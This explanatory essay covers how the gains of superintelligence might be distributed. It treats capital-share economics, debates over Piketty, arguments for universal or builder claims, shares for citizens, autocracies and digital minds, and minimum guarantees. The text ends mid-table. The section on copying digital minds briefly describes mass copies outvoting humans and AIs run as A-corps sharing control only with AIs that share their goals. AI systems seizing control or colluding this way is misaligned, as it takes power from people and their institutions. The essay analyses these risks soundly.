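# Distributing the gains of superintelligence: who should receive them, in what form, and who should control resources

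## How superintelligence could change who earns, owns and governs

If superintelligent machines come to do most of the work that people now do for pay, who should receive what the machines produce, and who should control them? This is a question in economics, political philosophy and AI policy. Most working-age adults live mainly on wages, their own or a relative's. Employers and governments need their work, which also gives them some political influence. Advanced AI could take away the wages and the influence at once, even as the world produces far more than it does now.

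Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though definitions vary. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) includes scientific creativity and social skills in this. Cognitive work excludes physical work such as plumbing and fruit picking, so economists who model a fully automated economy usually assume capable robots as well.

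The gains are the extra income, goods, knowledge and newly usable resources that advanced AI makes possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind medicine that greatly extends healthy life, greater material comfort for everyone than the rich now enjoy, and resources in space that suddenly become worth claiming. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of assets, as profit, interest or rent, rather than to workers. In developed countries it has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent.

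### Why output can rise while the wage share falls

Most machines so far have needed people to operate them. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each one earns them less and employers compete harder for workers, which raises wages. Economists call tools and labor complements when they behave this way.

When a machine can do the whole job, a firm replaces the worker once running the machine costs less than the wage. The firm gets more work for its money, so output rises, but the payment that used to go to the worker now goes to the machine's owner. The owner can build another machine, which needs no extra worker either, so output grows with the number of machines while the number of workers stays the same.

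How far this goes depends first on how easily machines substitute for people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ: the percentage by which firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative price of the two changes by one percent. In the standard formula, with *K* for capital and *L* for labour,

$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} \propto \left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

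Suppose an economy pays 40 percent of its income to capital and 60 percent to labour, and the same workers then get ten times as many machines. The effect on capital's share depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. The share falls to about 6 percent if σ is 0.5 and rises to about 68 percent if σ is 2. Most estimates from past data put σ below 1, but those data cover machines such as looms and forklifts, and AGI would be a different kind of capital.

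Wages can rise even as a larger share of income goes to owners. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), this happens when the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI is between 1 and about 3. Above that range, labour's share still shrinks, but wages fall too.

The second condition concerns bottlenecks, the tasks without which growth stalls. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can in principle do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy automates every bottleneck, and people keep at most some supplementary work that growth does not depend on. Their pay moves toward the cost of the computing that would replace them. If four dollars of computing can do an hour of bookkeeping, no employer will pay a human bookkeeper much more than four dollars an hour. Wages in this model stay positive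 and are on average higher than before AGI. But because computing power keeps growing and human working hours do not, labour's share of income tends to zero.

A single essential task that machines cannot do would change that. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds a physical job of this kind and assumes a production function in which each type of work earns a fixed fraction of income. If physical work's fraction is 30 percent, human workers keep receiving 30 percent of output however much computing power there is. But if a robot can do the job at any finite cost, Restrepo's limit returns once computing is plentiful enough. New kinds of human work also matter. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share settles near 40 percent if automation creates no new tasks for people and near 60 percent if new tasks keep pace. Some customers may also want a person to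 do the work, an exception that *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) notes for goods made "by hand".

The third condition is who owns whatever stays scarce. Chips and power stations are scarce now, and land and minerals may be later. Owners of natural resources receive only about 5 percent of world income now, but they could receive most of it if robot factories became plentiful.

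### An economy of 100 that grows to 1,000

In a hypothetical economy, 100 people earn equal wages. The economy produces 100 units of income, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to owners of capital. After automation it produces 1,000 units, of which 50 go to wages and 950 to owners. The labour share falls from 60 percent to 5 percent. In this harsher case, total wages fall too.

The income of someone who owns no capital falls from 0.6 to 0.5, a loss of a sixth, while average income rises from 1 to 10. Someone who owns an average portfolio, one hundredth of all the capital, also sees their income rise from 1 to 10, so the lost wages make little difference to them.

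Hardly anyone owns an average-sized portfolio, though. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, report that of the public stocks American households owned in 2023, the richest 1 percent held 54 percent, the next 9 percent held 39 percent, the next 40 percent held 6 percent, and the poorer half held 1 percent. The lower rows of the table divide capital income in those proportions.

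| Person | Income before | Income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns nothing | 0.60 | 0.50 | down 17% |
| Owns an average portfolio | 1.00 | 10.00 | 10 times |
| One of the poorer 50 | 0.61 | 0.69 | up 13% |
| One of the next 40 | 0.66 | 1.93 | 2.9 times |
| One of the next 9 | 2.33 | 41.67 | 18 times |
| The richest person | 22.20 | 513.50 | 23 times |

Looking only at stocks exaggerates the gap, since wealth as a whole is less concentrated. But the poorer half of Americans keep about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a modest house doesn't help build or run an automated economy. Living standards also depend on prices, so a person on 0.5 may live better than you would expect from that number if they spend mostly on machine-made goods, or worse if they spend mostly on rent.

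### "Capital in the 22nd Century" and a reply

The stock figures come from *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), a December 2025 essay that set off much of the recent argument. Trammell and Patel revisit the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that, without strong redistribution, wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn better returns. They think he was wrong about the past, for the reason the hammer example illustrates, but that his account becomes roughly right once machines can replace workers, because the correction then stops.

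If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no shocks to their wealth, income inequality would settle at a very high level. The authors suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person gets all the income. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to rise even further because large investors can buy into private companies that small savers cannot, and those companies' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is importing machinery for underused workers to operate. The authors conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

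In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may well rise, but argues that it doesn't follow that the share will reach 100 percent. Unless machines can perfectly replace people in every task, labour's share reaches zero only if capital accumulates forever. Investors keep adding machines only while the return covers the machines' loss of value and compensates investors for waiting. Fast progress makes machines lose value sooner because it makes last year's hardware obsolete. If machines lose 30 percent of their value a year and savers want 3 percent on top, each new machine must earn 33 percent a year, no matter how much capital already exists. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

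A person with no assets could earn much more and still fall further behind the average. With a capital share of 80 percent, the economy of 1,000 pays 200 in wages, or 2 per worker, which is more than three times the old wage. But that worker's income falls from 60 percent of the average to 20 percent.

Albrecht's hurdle is serious, but we cannot tell from today's data whether a fully automated economy would clear it. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5 percent. Even if accumulation has a limit, workers are not guaranteed to benefit, because landowners may collect the difference if land eventually runs short.

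Albrecht's second objection is that the tax could lower wages. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, they will respond to the tax by building less, and workers with fewer machines earn less. Workers bear more of the burden when capital can multiply and move more easily. Trammell and Patel concede that their tax would slow growth, and they call for international coordination because capital can flee, but Albrecht points out that coordination does not stop people from saving less. His argument is strongest during the transition, while people still depend on wages, and weakest in the end state that worries Trammell and Patel.

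### Late 2026

AI capabilities have changed much faster than employment. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 41.3 percent.

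US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. That rate makes the labour market look a little stronger than it was, because employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and 178,000 people left the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Retirements and the immigration crackdown partly explain the smaller workforce. Investment in AI has also created factory and construction jobs. Bill Adams, a bank economist quoted in Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026), thinks AI is holding back hiring in some industries and adding jobs in others. Young Americans have had a much harder time entering the labour market, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026).

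None of this looks like mass replacement of workers. Unemployment is also a poor measure of the mechanism above, since people can keep their jobs while owners take a growing share of income. The owners' share, called the capital share, is a better measure, and it has recently been as high as 44 percent in the American nonfarm business sector.

### From "benefit all" to harder questions

People who expected superintelligence were asking who should benefit long before AI's effects on jobs appeared in employment data. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that at least all humans should get a significant share of the benefits. He thought including everyone mattered more than the exact distribution, because if the total were vast enough, even a tiny share would give someone a very long and very good life.

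Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* proposed the common good principle: people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 28*, he favoured adopting the principle early because nobody yet knows who stands to gain most. One reader in the group doubted that it would last, since everyone would favour it beforehand but whoever pulled ahead would be unlikely to share.

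The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a set of 23 principles from a conference that year, repeats the idea almost word for word and adds that superintelligence should not serve one state or organization. Under two other principles, AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible, and the prosperity it creates should reach all of humanity. OpenAI made a similar commitment in its 2018 Charter, which declares a primary duty to humanity and commits the company to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, added in *Our principles* (2026) that governments may need to consider "new economic models" so that everyone can take part.

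These texts rule out less than they seem to. In the table above, every group of stockholders ends up richer, the poorer half by 13 percent, while 1 percent of people receive just over half of all income. Everyone in that economy benefits, but most signatories would presumably reject it as not "shared broadly". The principles do not make clear how widely gains must be spread to meet that standard.

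Distributing the gains of superintelligence raises several separate questions. The first is who has a claim. Candidates include the investors and engineers behind the systems, the citizens of the countries that host them, everyone alive, people not yet born, and perhaps even digital minds (software systems that may have interests of their own). The second is how much each of them can claim, whether enough to live well, an equal share, or something in between. The third is what form the share takes. It could be cash, public services, company stock or computing power, and two shares worth the same today may be worth very different amounts in ten years. The fourth is who controls the assets. A state fund that pays every citizen a dividend can produce the same incomes as a scheme that gives citizens the assets outright, but a government can stop the fund's payments. Finally, somebody has to decide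 all this, either now, while the winners are still uncertain, or later, when the winners may be the ones deciding.

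## Who has a claim to the gains, and on what grounds

The broadest answer is that everyone alive has a claim, including people who had no part in building superintelligence. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend this answer at length in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026). Both work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose profits would be at stake, but they write in a personal capacity.

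In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mother and child in a difficult birth. The family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Forceps became standard practice only after the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn presented a similar device in 1723. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the modern three-point seat belt. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent for free, and the belt has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

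Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's central claim is that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technology. They define advanced technology as technology that transforms many parts of life and could do enormous good. People benefit materially when they actually receive goods or services, so a chance to buy something they can't afford doesn't count. The claim covers only benefits, and it leaves open whether everyone should also have a say in how companies and governments run AI.

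### Five arguments for a universal claim

The argument from human rights starts with people's right to the basics of a decent life, such as food, health care, shelter and schooling. Others have a duty to help anyone who lacks them. If a technology is the only way to provide these basics, or the best realistic way, people who lack them have a claim to it. Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights goes further and lists a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits.

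One objection is that human rights bind states and not companies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when a state fails in its duty, the duty passes to whoever is able to help, which may well include a company with a powerful AI system. They concede that a human rights claim ends once people have the basics, so it would not entitle anyone to a share of the remaining gains. What counts as the basics can expand, though, because the standard for a decent life depends on what is possible at the time. If AI makes much better medicine cheap, people may come to have a right to it.

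Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. Act consequentialists hold that we must always do whatever produces the best results overall. That would support the central claim directly, but many philosophers reject the theory as far too demanding. So Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer a weaker premise, that you ought to do something extraordinarily good if you can do it with little sacrifice. This premise covers every kind of benefit, and the recipients need not be poor.

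One objection is that advanced AI is very expensive to build. Proponents reply that the cost should be weighed against the good it does, and that even a very large cost is small compared with benefits for billions of people. They acknowledge that some philosophers disagree and count what the giver loses regardless of how much others gain. The argument seems strongest for things that are cheap to copy, such as a drug formula or a trained model, and weaker for chips and land, because giving these to one person leaves less for others.

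The argument from circumstances of birth is based on luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. Luck egalitarians think that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and that the lucky have a responsibility to do something about it. This claim continues after poverty ends, for as long as people's prospects depend on where they were born, or presumably on whether their parents owned shares in the right companies. People who have already had good luck have a weaker claim on these grounds, so the argument is less universal than it sounds.

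Critics can ask why anyone should share technology when they could send money instead. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that access to technology shapes a country's opportunities for decades, and that rich countries aren't sending enough money anyway. Other critics accept that the birth lottery is unfair but deny that this obliges anyone to fix it. In response, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh appeal mostly to the importance of fairness in ordinary moral life, and then to their argument about economic institutions.

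One argument starts from the "global tree of knowledge", the stock of ideas, data and methods that humanity has built up over millennia. AI developers draw on centuries of mathematics and on enormous amounts of other people's writing. On this view, science is a shared practice for the common good, so those who profit from it should give something back. People alive today keep the practice going by mining the minerals, training the engineers and funding the laboratories through taxes, so the argument also gives them a claim to a fair return beyond the wages and services they already receive. Because these claims don't depend on need, they would still hold if poverty ended.

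The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that you don't owe people anything just because you benefit from something they chose to provide. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it, rather than benefiting passively.

A harder objection is that a small child or a fisher on a remote island may have contributed nothing. The paper's main reply is that since nobody can trace contributions person by person, the best way to pay all the contributors is to pay everyone. This is the weakest step in the argument, because it makes the fisher's claim depend on our inability to trace contributions, and superintelligence might trace them far better than we can. The fallback is that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common. That would give the fisher a claim even if every contribution could be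 traced, though it needs a separate defence.

The last argument is that people who profit from unjust global economic institutions share a responsibility to repair them, and that AI is a powerful tool for doing so. The rules of world trade and finance shape everyone's life, and powerful states enforce them, but most people never agreed to them. Philosophers who think a state must justify its laws to its citizens often think these rules need a similar justification to everyone who lives under them. The present rules would be hard to justify. About 650 million people go hungry, for instance, and the rules let political elites sell off their countries' natural resources.

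Philosophers disagree about how much justice demands across borders, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy fails even the modest standards. This is enough to show that rich countries and companies owe something now. How long the claim on them lasts depends on which standard is right. If justice only requires that everyone has enough, the claim ends once everyone does, but it could last forever if justice requires that inequalities benefit the worst off, as some philosophers hold.

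Superintelligence might create a world in which nobody is poor, and the human rights argument would not apply there. The case for sharing the gains would then rest on the other arguments, which are more contested. The paper argues that together these arguments show that everyone should get something significant in nearly any circumstances like today's, but it does not say how much. It also accepts that inventors may deserve more than others, and rejects only the idea that they may keep all the benefits. A settlement that doubled every poor person's income and made a few founders a million times richer might be acceptable on this view.

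### The case for the builders

Nozick offered the best-known defence of people who end up with a great deal. As Eric Mack explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick held that you are entitled to what you have if you justly acquired it when nobody owned it, received it from someone who was entitled to it, or got it back as compensation for an earlier wrong. On this theory, it doesn't matter whether the overall distribution looks equal or deserved.

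Nozick's famous example, about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, starts with whatever distribution of income you think is just. A million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000. Nozick asks how the result could be unjust if the fans were entitled to their quarters and gave them up willingly. Similarly, if 500 million people willingly pay $20 a month for an AI system, the company takes in $120 billion a year, and Nozick would ask how someone who had no claim on the subscribers' money acquires a claim on the company's. By the same reasoning, the Chamberlens violated nobody's rights by hiding the forceps, although it was heartless.

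Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments imply that outsiders already had a claim, based on their needs or contributions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also question where exclusive property comes from. Owning your body mostly concerns you, but owning an invention gives everyone else a duty not to use it. It is not obvious how one person can impose that duty on billions of others just by inventing something.

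Nozick's theory supports AI companies' claims less than it first appears to, because it protects only holdings that were justly acquired and transferred. Luck doesn't undermine a company's claim, since Chamberlain didn't have to deserve his height. Neither does the use of public research, if governments gave the results away without conditions. Humanity's writings are a harder case, because a company that trained its models on text it had no right to use would owe compensation under the theory. But Nozick never spelled out what counts as just acquisition or transfer, as Mack points out, so the theory doesn't settle whether training on a public web page is more like reading in a library or more like theft.

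Nozick also accepted a limit that goes back to John Locke, that people may not take things out of common use if this leaves others worse off than they would otherwise have been. How much this requires of owners depends on the baseline against which we compare people's later position. If the baseline is a wilderness without property, almost everyone is better off today and owners owe others little. But if automation left some people unable to get what they could have produced for themselves in that wilderness, even a libertarian could want the state to step in.

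Mack (2026), in *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, cites the philosopher Hillel Steiner's point that Nozick's Chamberlain example is an objection to correcting a distribution after every trade, not to dividing something up once at the start and letting people trade from there. This matters for gains that nobody owns yet, such as resources in space.

Some people instead defend the builders' wealth by saying they deserve it. Deserving wealth is different from being entitled to it, and Nozick rejected desert as a basis for justice in holdings. A founder's heirs can be fully entitled to a fortune they did nothing to deserve. A researcher whose idea made the product work may deserve a lot but have signed away the rights for a salary.

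Luck complicates claims based on desert. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention that penicillin came from a stray Petri dish, and that even in organized research nobody knows in advance which approach will work. So does the difficulty of separating one contribution from another. Suppose an AI system is worth 100, but would be worth nothing if either the company's work or the public stock of knowledge were missing. Measured by what would be lost without it, each contribution is worth 100. Together they add up to 200, so this test can't be used to divide the 100. And if a rival company would have built the same system a year later, the first company only contributed a year's head start. By this standard, the Chamberlens have a weak claim. Palfijn invented a similar device without their help, so they could only have given the world the forceps sooner, and they kept them secret until that advantage was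 gone.

The most practical argument for rewarding builders is that otherwise they won't build. Say a project costs $10 billion and has a one in five chance of success. Investors need $50 billion from a success to break even on average, and perhaps $60 billion to make the risk worthwhile. If a successful project earns $1 trillion, this argument justifies letting investors keep $60 billion, but not the other $940 billion. Seizing the $940 billion afterwards would still discourage future investors, though a rule that everyone knew in advance would do so less.

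Incentives matter for the other contributors too. If the public paid for the early research, it already carried some of the risk, so private investors need less of a reward. If AI companies train on people's writing and the writers can no longer make a living, there will be less good writing to train on. Investors choose how much money to risk, but other people are exposed to any dangerous systems AI companies build without having agreed to it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that this exposure may itself create a claim to compensation.

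This conflicts with a universal claim to the gains only if the builders claim all of them. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) also tentatively holds that global fairness leaves room for sizable private returns.

### Fellow citizens or everyone

Most governments help their own citizens far more than foreigners, even when the foreigners are poorer. If they share the gains from AI the same way, most of humanity could be left out. Imagine a world of 100 people who each have an income of 1. Four of them live in the country with the AI companies, just as about 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States. AI then adds 900 to the world's total income.

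If the host country shares the gains equally among its citizens, each of them gets an extra 225 and the other 96 people get nothing. If all 100 people share equally, each gets 9. If the country shares half the gains among its citizens and half among all 100 people, each citizen gets 117 and each foreigner gets 4.5. The foreigners are then more than five times as rich as before, but still have less than 5 percent of what a citizen has.

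There are decent arguments for giving citizens more. Their taxes paid for the universities and the power grid, and they live under the laws that protect the companies. Their government is the one that can tax the companies, and it answers to them. But the argument from taxes only justifies a return on what they contributed, which is probably much less than 225 each. Much of the knowledge and many of the minerals came from other countries. Any advantage citizens get beyond that return looks a lot like luck in where they were born.

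You can favour your compatriots and still accept that foreigners have a claim. The two positions conflict over how much foreigners should get, which the central claim doesn't settle. Bostrom and Shulman think all humans should have access to at least a "fantastically good life". With less confidence, they suggest that each person should get at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and with less confidence still, that present humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, such as 10 percent. One quadrillionth each for about 8.2 billion people adds up to less than a thousandth of 1 percent of these resources. Dividing the 10 percent equally would give each person about 12,000 times as much.

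### Shares for people who live under autocrats

A global division probably has to go through governments, and some of those governments are dictatorships. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Any such agreement raises the question of what each government may do with superintelligence afterwards. If countries received shares in proportion to population, the Chinese government would get about a sixth of the total. A ruler with superintelligent police and soldiers might never lose power, and if the country's share included resources in space, that ruler's successors could control far more people than have ever lived.

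In Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments, the claims belong to individuals. Someone who lives under a dictator needs medicine as much as anyone else, and the dictator has no claim of his own to their share. The world already makes the mistake of treating rulers as owners when it lets whoever controls a country sell its oil and keep the money.

One way to share the gains with people living under an autocracy is to pay them directly, or to send things that are hard to turn into power, such as vaccines rather than data centers. This only partly keeps the gains from the government, which can tax or confiscate what its citizens receive and spend the money it saves on medicine on the police. Another option is to hold the share in trust until the citizens can control it. But a powerful autocracy has no reason to sign an agreement that gives it nothing, and it may race to build its own superintelligence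 or start a war.

Leaving autocracies out doesn't remove the risk of dictatorship either, because a democracy with sole control of superintelligence may not stay a democracy. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares an international project with one run by the United States alone. The advantages of the international version include tighter limits on any single country's power, which make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely, and a better chance of a formal agreement to share the benefits. The worry about autocrats is therefore a good reason to limit what any government can do with its share, including the governments we currently trust, but a much weaker reason to give citizens of autocracies less.

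### People not yet born, and people already dead

If the world divided the gains equally among everyone alive on a certain day, a child born the next morning would get only what their parents chose to give them. Around 130 million children are born each year, so within a few decades a large part of humanity would depend on inheritance.

One fix is for each share to return to a common pool when its holder dies, to be given to newborns. This works if births and deaths balance. But AI may lead to medicine that greatly extends life. If people stopped dying and births continued at today's rate, the number of claimants would double in about 63 years, and the average share would halve unless the pool grew. The first generation would have to accept smaller shares over time, limit having children, or give less to people born later.

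Person-affecting views in ethics cast doubt on whether people who don't exist yet have any claim to the gains. On these views, what matters is how our actions affect particular people, and there is no moral reason to create extra people just because they would be happy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that, because different policies lead to different people being born, a strict version would give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, a conclusion most people reject.

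A weaker version gives extra weight to people who already exist without ignoring everyone else. It fits the common-sense view that we can owe something to the children who will be born whatever we decide, even if we have no duty to fill the universe with as many happy people as possible. Bostrom and Shulman note that someone who does believe in that larger duty need not be in a hurry. Happy lives count equally towards it wherever and whenever they occur, so its supporters could receive most of their share in distant galaxies in the far future.

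Bostrom and Shulman think it is possible that past generations should count as equal beneficiaries, and very plausible that they should get some consideration, such as more than 1 percent of humanity's total. We might benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes. They built most of the tree of knowledge, which gives their claim some support, but we could also reciprocate by passing the benefits on to the living.

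### Digital minds

Some future claimants may be digital minds. Nobody knows whether any current software has interests that matter morally, and philosophers disagree about what would give it such interests. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that a system could be conscious and still have no moral claims, for example if none of its experiences felt good or bad, while some philosophers think a system could have moral claims without being conscious.

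If digital minds have interests, it is hard to justify leaving them out. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of neurons or silicon. Several of the arguments above readily apply to digital minds too. Beneficence applies to any being that can benefit, and a digital mind that does scientific research contributes more to knowledge than most humans do. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imaginary AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She can't vote, own property or sign a contract, and has no say over the rules that govern her life. If an AI like Emma is possible, her makers' treatment of her looks seriously wrong.

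But Shulman and Bostrom also show that equal treatment could be disastrous for humans. Digital minds may need far fewer resources than humans do. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, then each month of human life uses energy that could support 120 months of digital life. Digital minds may also think thousands of times faster and feel pleasures more intense than any human can. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being a super-beneficiary. A utilitarian who wanted the most well-being possible would give all the resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out.

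*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020) argues that the paper it criticizes mixes up two possibilities. A single digital mind might have a stronger claim than any human, or a great many minds with ordinary claims might together outweigh humans. Limits on copying can address the second possibility, but not a single enormous mind that can use a galaxy's worth of resources.

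### What happens when claimants can copy themselves

The number of digital minds causes problems even if each has the same claim as a human. Suppose 1,000 people share gains of 1,000,000 units a year equally, and each claimant gets one vote. A human needs 10 units a year to survive, and a digital mind needs 0.1. Someone then creates a digital mind and starts copying it.

| Digital minds | Yearly share per claimant | Digital minds' part of votes and income |
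|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| 1,001 | 500 | just over 50% |
| 99,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 9,999,000 | 0.1 | 99.99% |

With a million copies, a human receives a tenth of what they need to survive. Copying stays profitable as long as a share is worth more than the cost of running another copy. If *G* is the total gains, *H* the number of humans and *c* the yearly cost of a copy, it stops when the number of copies *N* reaches

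$$N = \frac{G}{c} - H$$

At that point everyone's share equals *c*, here 0.1. Economic growth doesn't raise the human share, because if the gains double, the number of copies roughly doubles too.

The political system fails much sooner. One person needs only 1,001 copies to outvote the humans, and running them takes about 100 units a year, a tenth of one person's original share. The new majority can then rewrite the rules of the division. If the copies all want what their maker designed them to want, their maker has taken control.

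Counting all the copies as one claimant would protect humans' share and remove the incentive to copy, since a million copies would get no more than one. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar for votes, where anyone who duplicates themselves has to share their vote with the duplicates. But if each copy really is a separate being with its own needs, this rule would leave it without enough to survive, because it would receive only about 0.001 units, a hundredth of what it needs to keep running.

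It also requires us to define a copy. Two copies that spend ten years in different jobs may end up as different as siblings, and we don't make identical twins share a vote. But a cheater could change each copy slightly and claim to have made a million new individuals. Even counting what exists at one moment is difficult. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats each running instance of a system as a separate subject, while according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026) there may be no single correct way to count the minds in a language model. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes how to avoid the problem by measuring computation instead of individuals. But dividing the gains this way would give the most to whoever owned the most chips.

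Economists have a standard theorem that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people start with and then letting markets work. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that the theorem assumes a fixed list of people. If agents can copy themselves, merge and split, somebody has to decide who is on the list before the government can redistribute anything.

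The law might avoid the question by creating its own units. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It can hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and each of its actions carries a digital certificate, so it doesn't matter how many AIs are inside. They expect the AIs in charge to guard the company's resources carefully and share control only with AIs that have the same goals. The A-corp is a promising way to hold AIs responsible for harm, its intended purpose. It wouldn't work for handing out equal shares, because anyone could register a million A-corps. And since humans own them, the AIs inside would still have no claims of their own.

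Another fix, suggested by Shulman and Bostrom, is that anyone who wants to create a new mind could first have to post a bond large enough to meet its needs. In the example, with a 5 percent return, a bond of 2 units would support one copy forever. If the copies then draw nothing from the common fund, each human keeps their 1,000 units and every copy's needs are met. But the bond doesn't protect elections, because someone could create a majority of 1,001 voting copies for about 2,000 units, or two years of one person's share. A bond of 20,000 units would give each copy the same income as a human and make copying expensive, but the rich could still buy votes. Bonds therefore need a separate rule about voting.

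The government could also set a quota on new minds. This sounds like a violation of reproductive freedom, so Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if humans could reproduce as quickly. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely restrict it, since welfare systems would go bankrupt almost immediately. The quota would therefore be a limit on fast reproduction rather than a prejudice against machines. Enforcing it is harder to work out, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor private computers, perhaps with digital inspectors that report crimes and then forget everything else. Whoever controlled the inspectors would have a great deal of power.

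Finally, humans could keep a fixed share of the total, so that adding digital minds reduces only the shares of other digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. A utilitarian would find the last option almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might consider it at least 90 percent as good as humans receiving everything, because the total would be so large.

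Whether a small fixed share of the gains is enough for humans depends on how large the economy becomes. In the example, 0.01 percent of the gains comes to 0.1 units per person, which is too little for anyone to survive. The economy would have to grow 100 times larger for the humans to survive on their share, and 10,000 times larger for them to get back their original 1,000 units. A fixed percentage should therefore come with a minimum amount that applies from the start. The humans would also need a way to keep their share once digital minds outnumber them. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing the new minds to want to respect the arrangement. They admit that we would be uneasy about engineering human children to agree with us, but reply that whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some preferences anyway.

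## Guaranteeing health, living conditions and political representation

People who disagree about who deserves the gains can often agree that the transition should leave nobody sicker, poorer or with less political say than before. A minimum guarantee makes this a rule by setting a level of health, living conditions and political representation below which no one may fall. It leaves open who gets the rest of the gains.

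Health and a decent income help people live almost any life they might choose. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* calls such things primary goods, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. Political representation belongs with them partly because people use it to defend their health and income.

No prominent statement about superintelligence seems to promise exactly these three goods. The closest wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose signatories want AI to "preserve self-governance and help create unprecedented health and prosperity". *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names five areas where he hopes AI will improve lives, among them physical health, poverty, and peace and governance. *The Future is for Everyone*, by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says that past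 technologies left more people sharing "greater prosperity, health, and freedom". These are hopes for humanity, and none sets a minimum that an individual could complain of not receiving. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights comes closer, with a right to take part in government (Article 21) and a right to a standard of living adequate for health (Article 25).

### Worse off than what?

A promise that no one will lose out needs a baseline to measure losses against, as Locke's limit on property does. The baseline could be what each person has now, or what they would have had if nobody had built superintelligence (the counterfactual baseline). A guarantee can also use neither and set a fixed, decent level for everyone.

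Mariam, an imaginary 35-year-old, lives in a poor country without free elections. The table shows how she is doing 20 years from now.

| | Today | Without superintelligence | Decent level | With superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age she can expect to reach | 70 | 75 | 80 | 78 |
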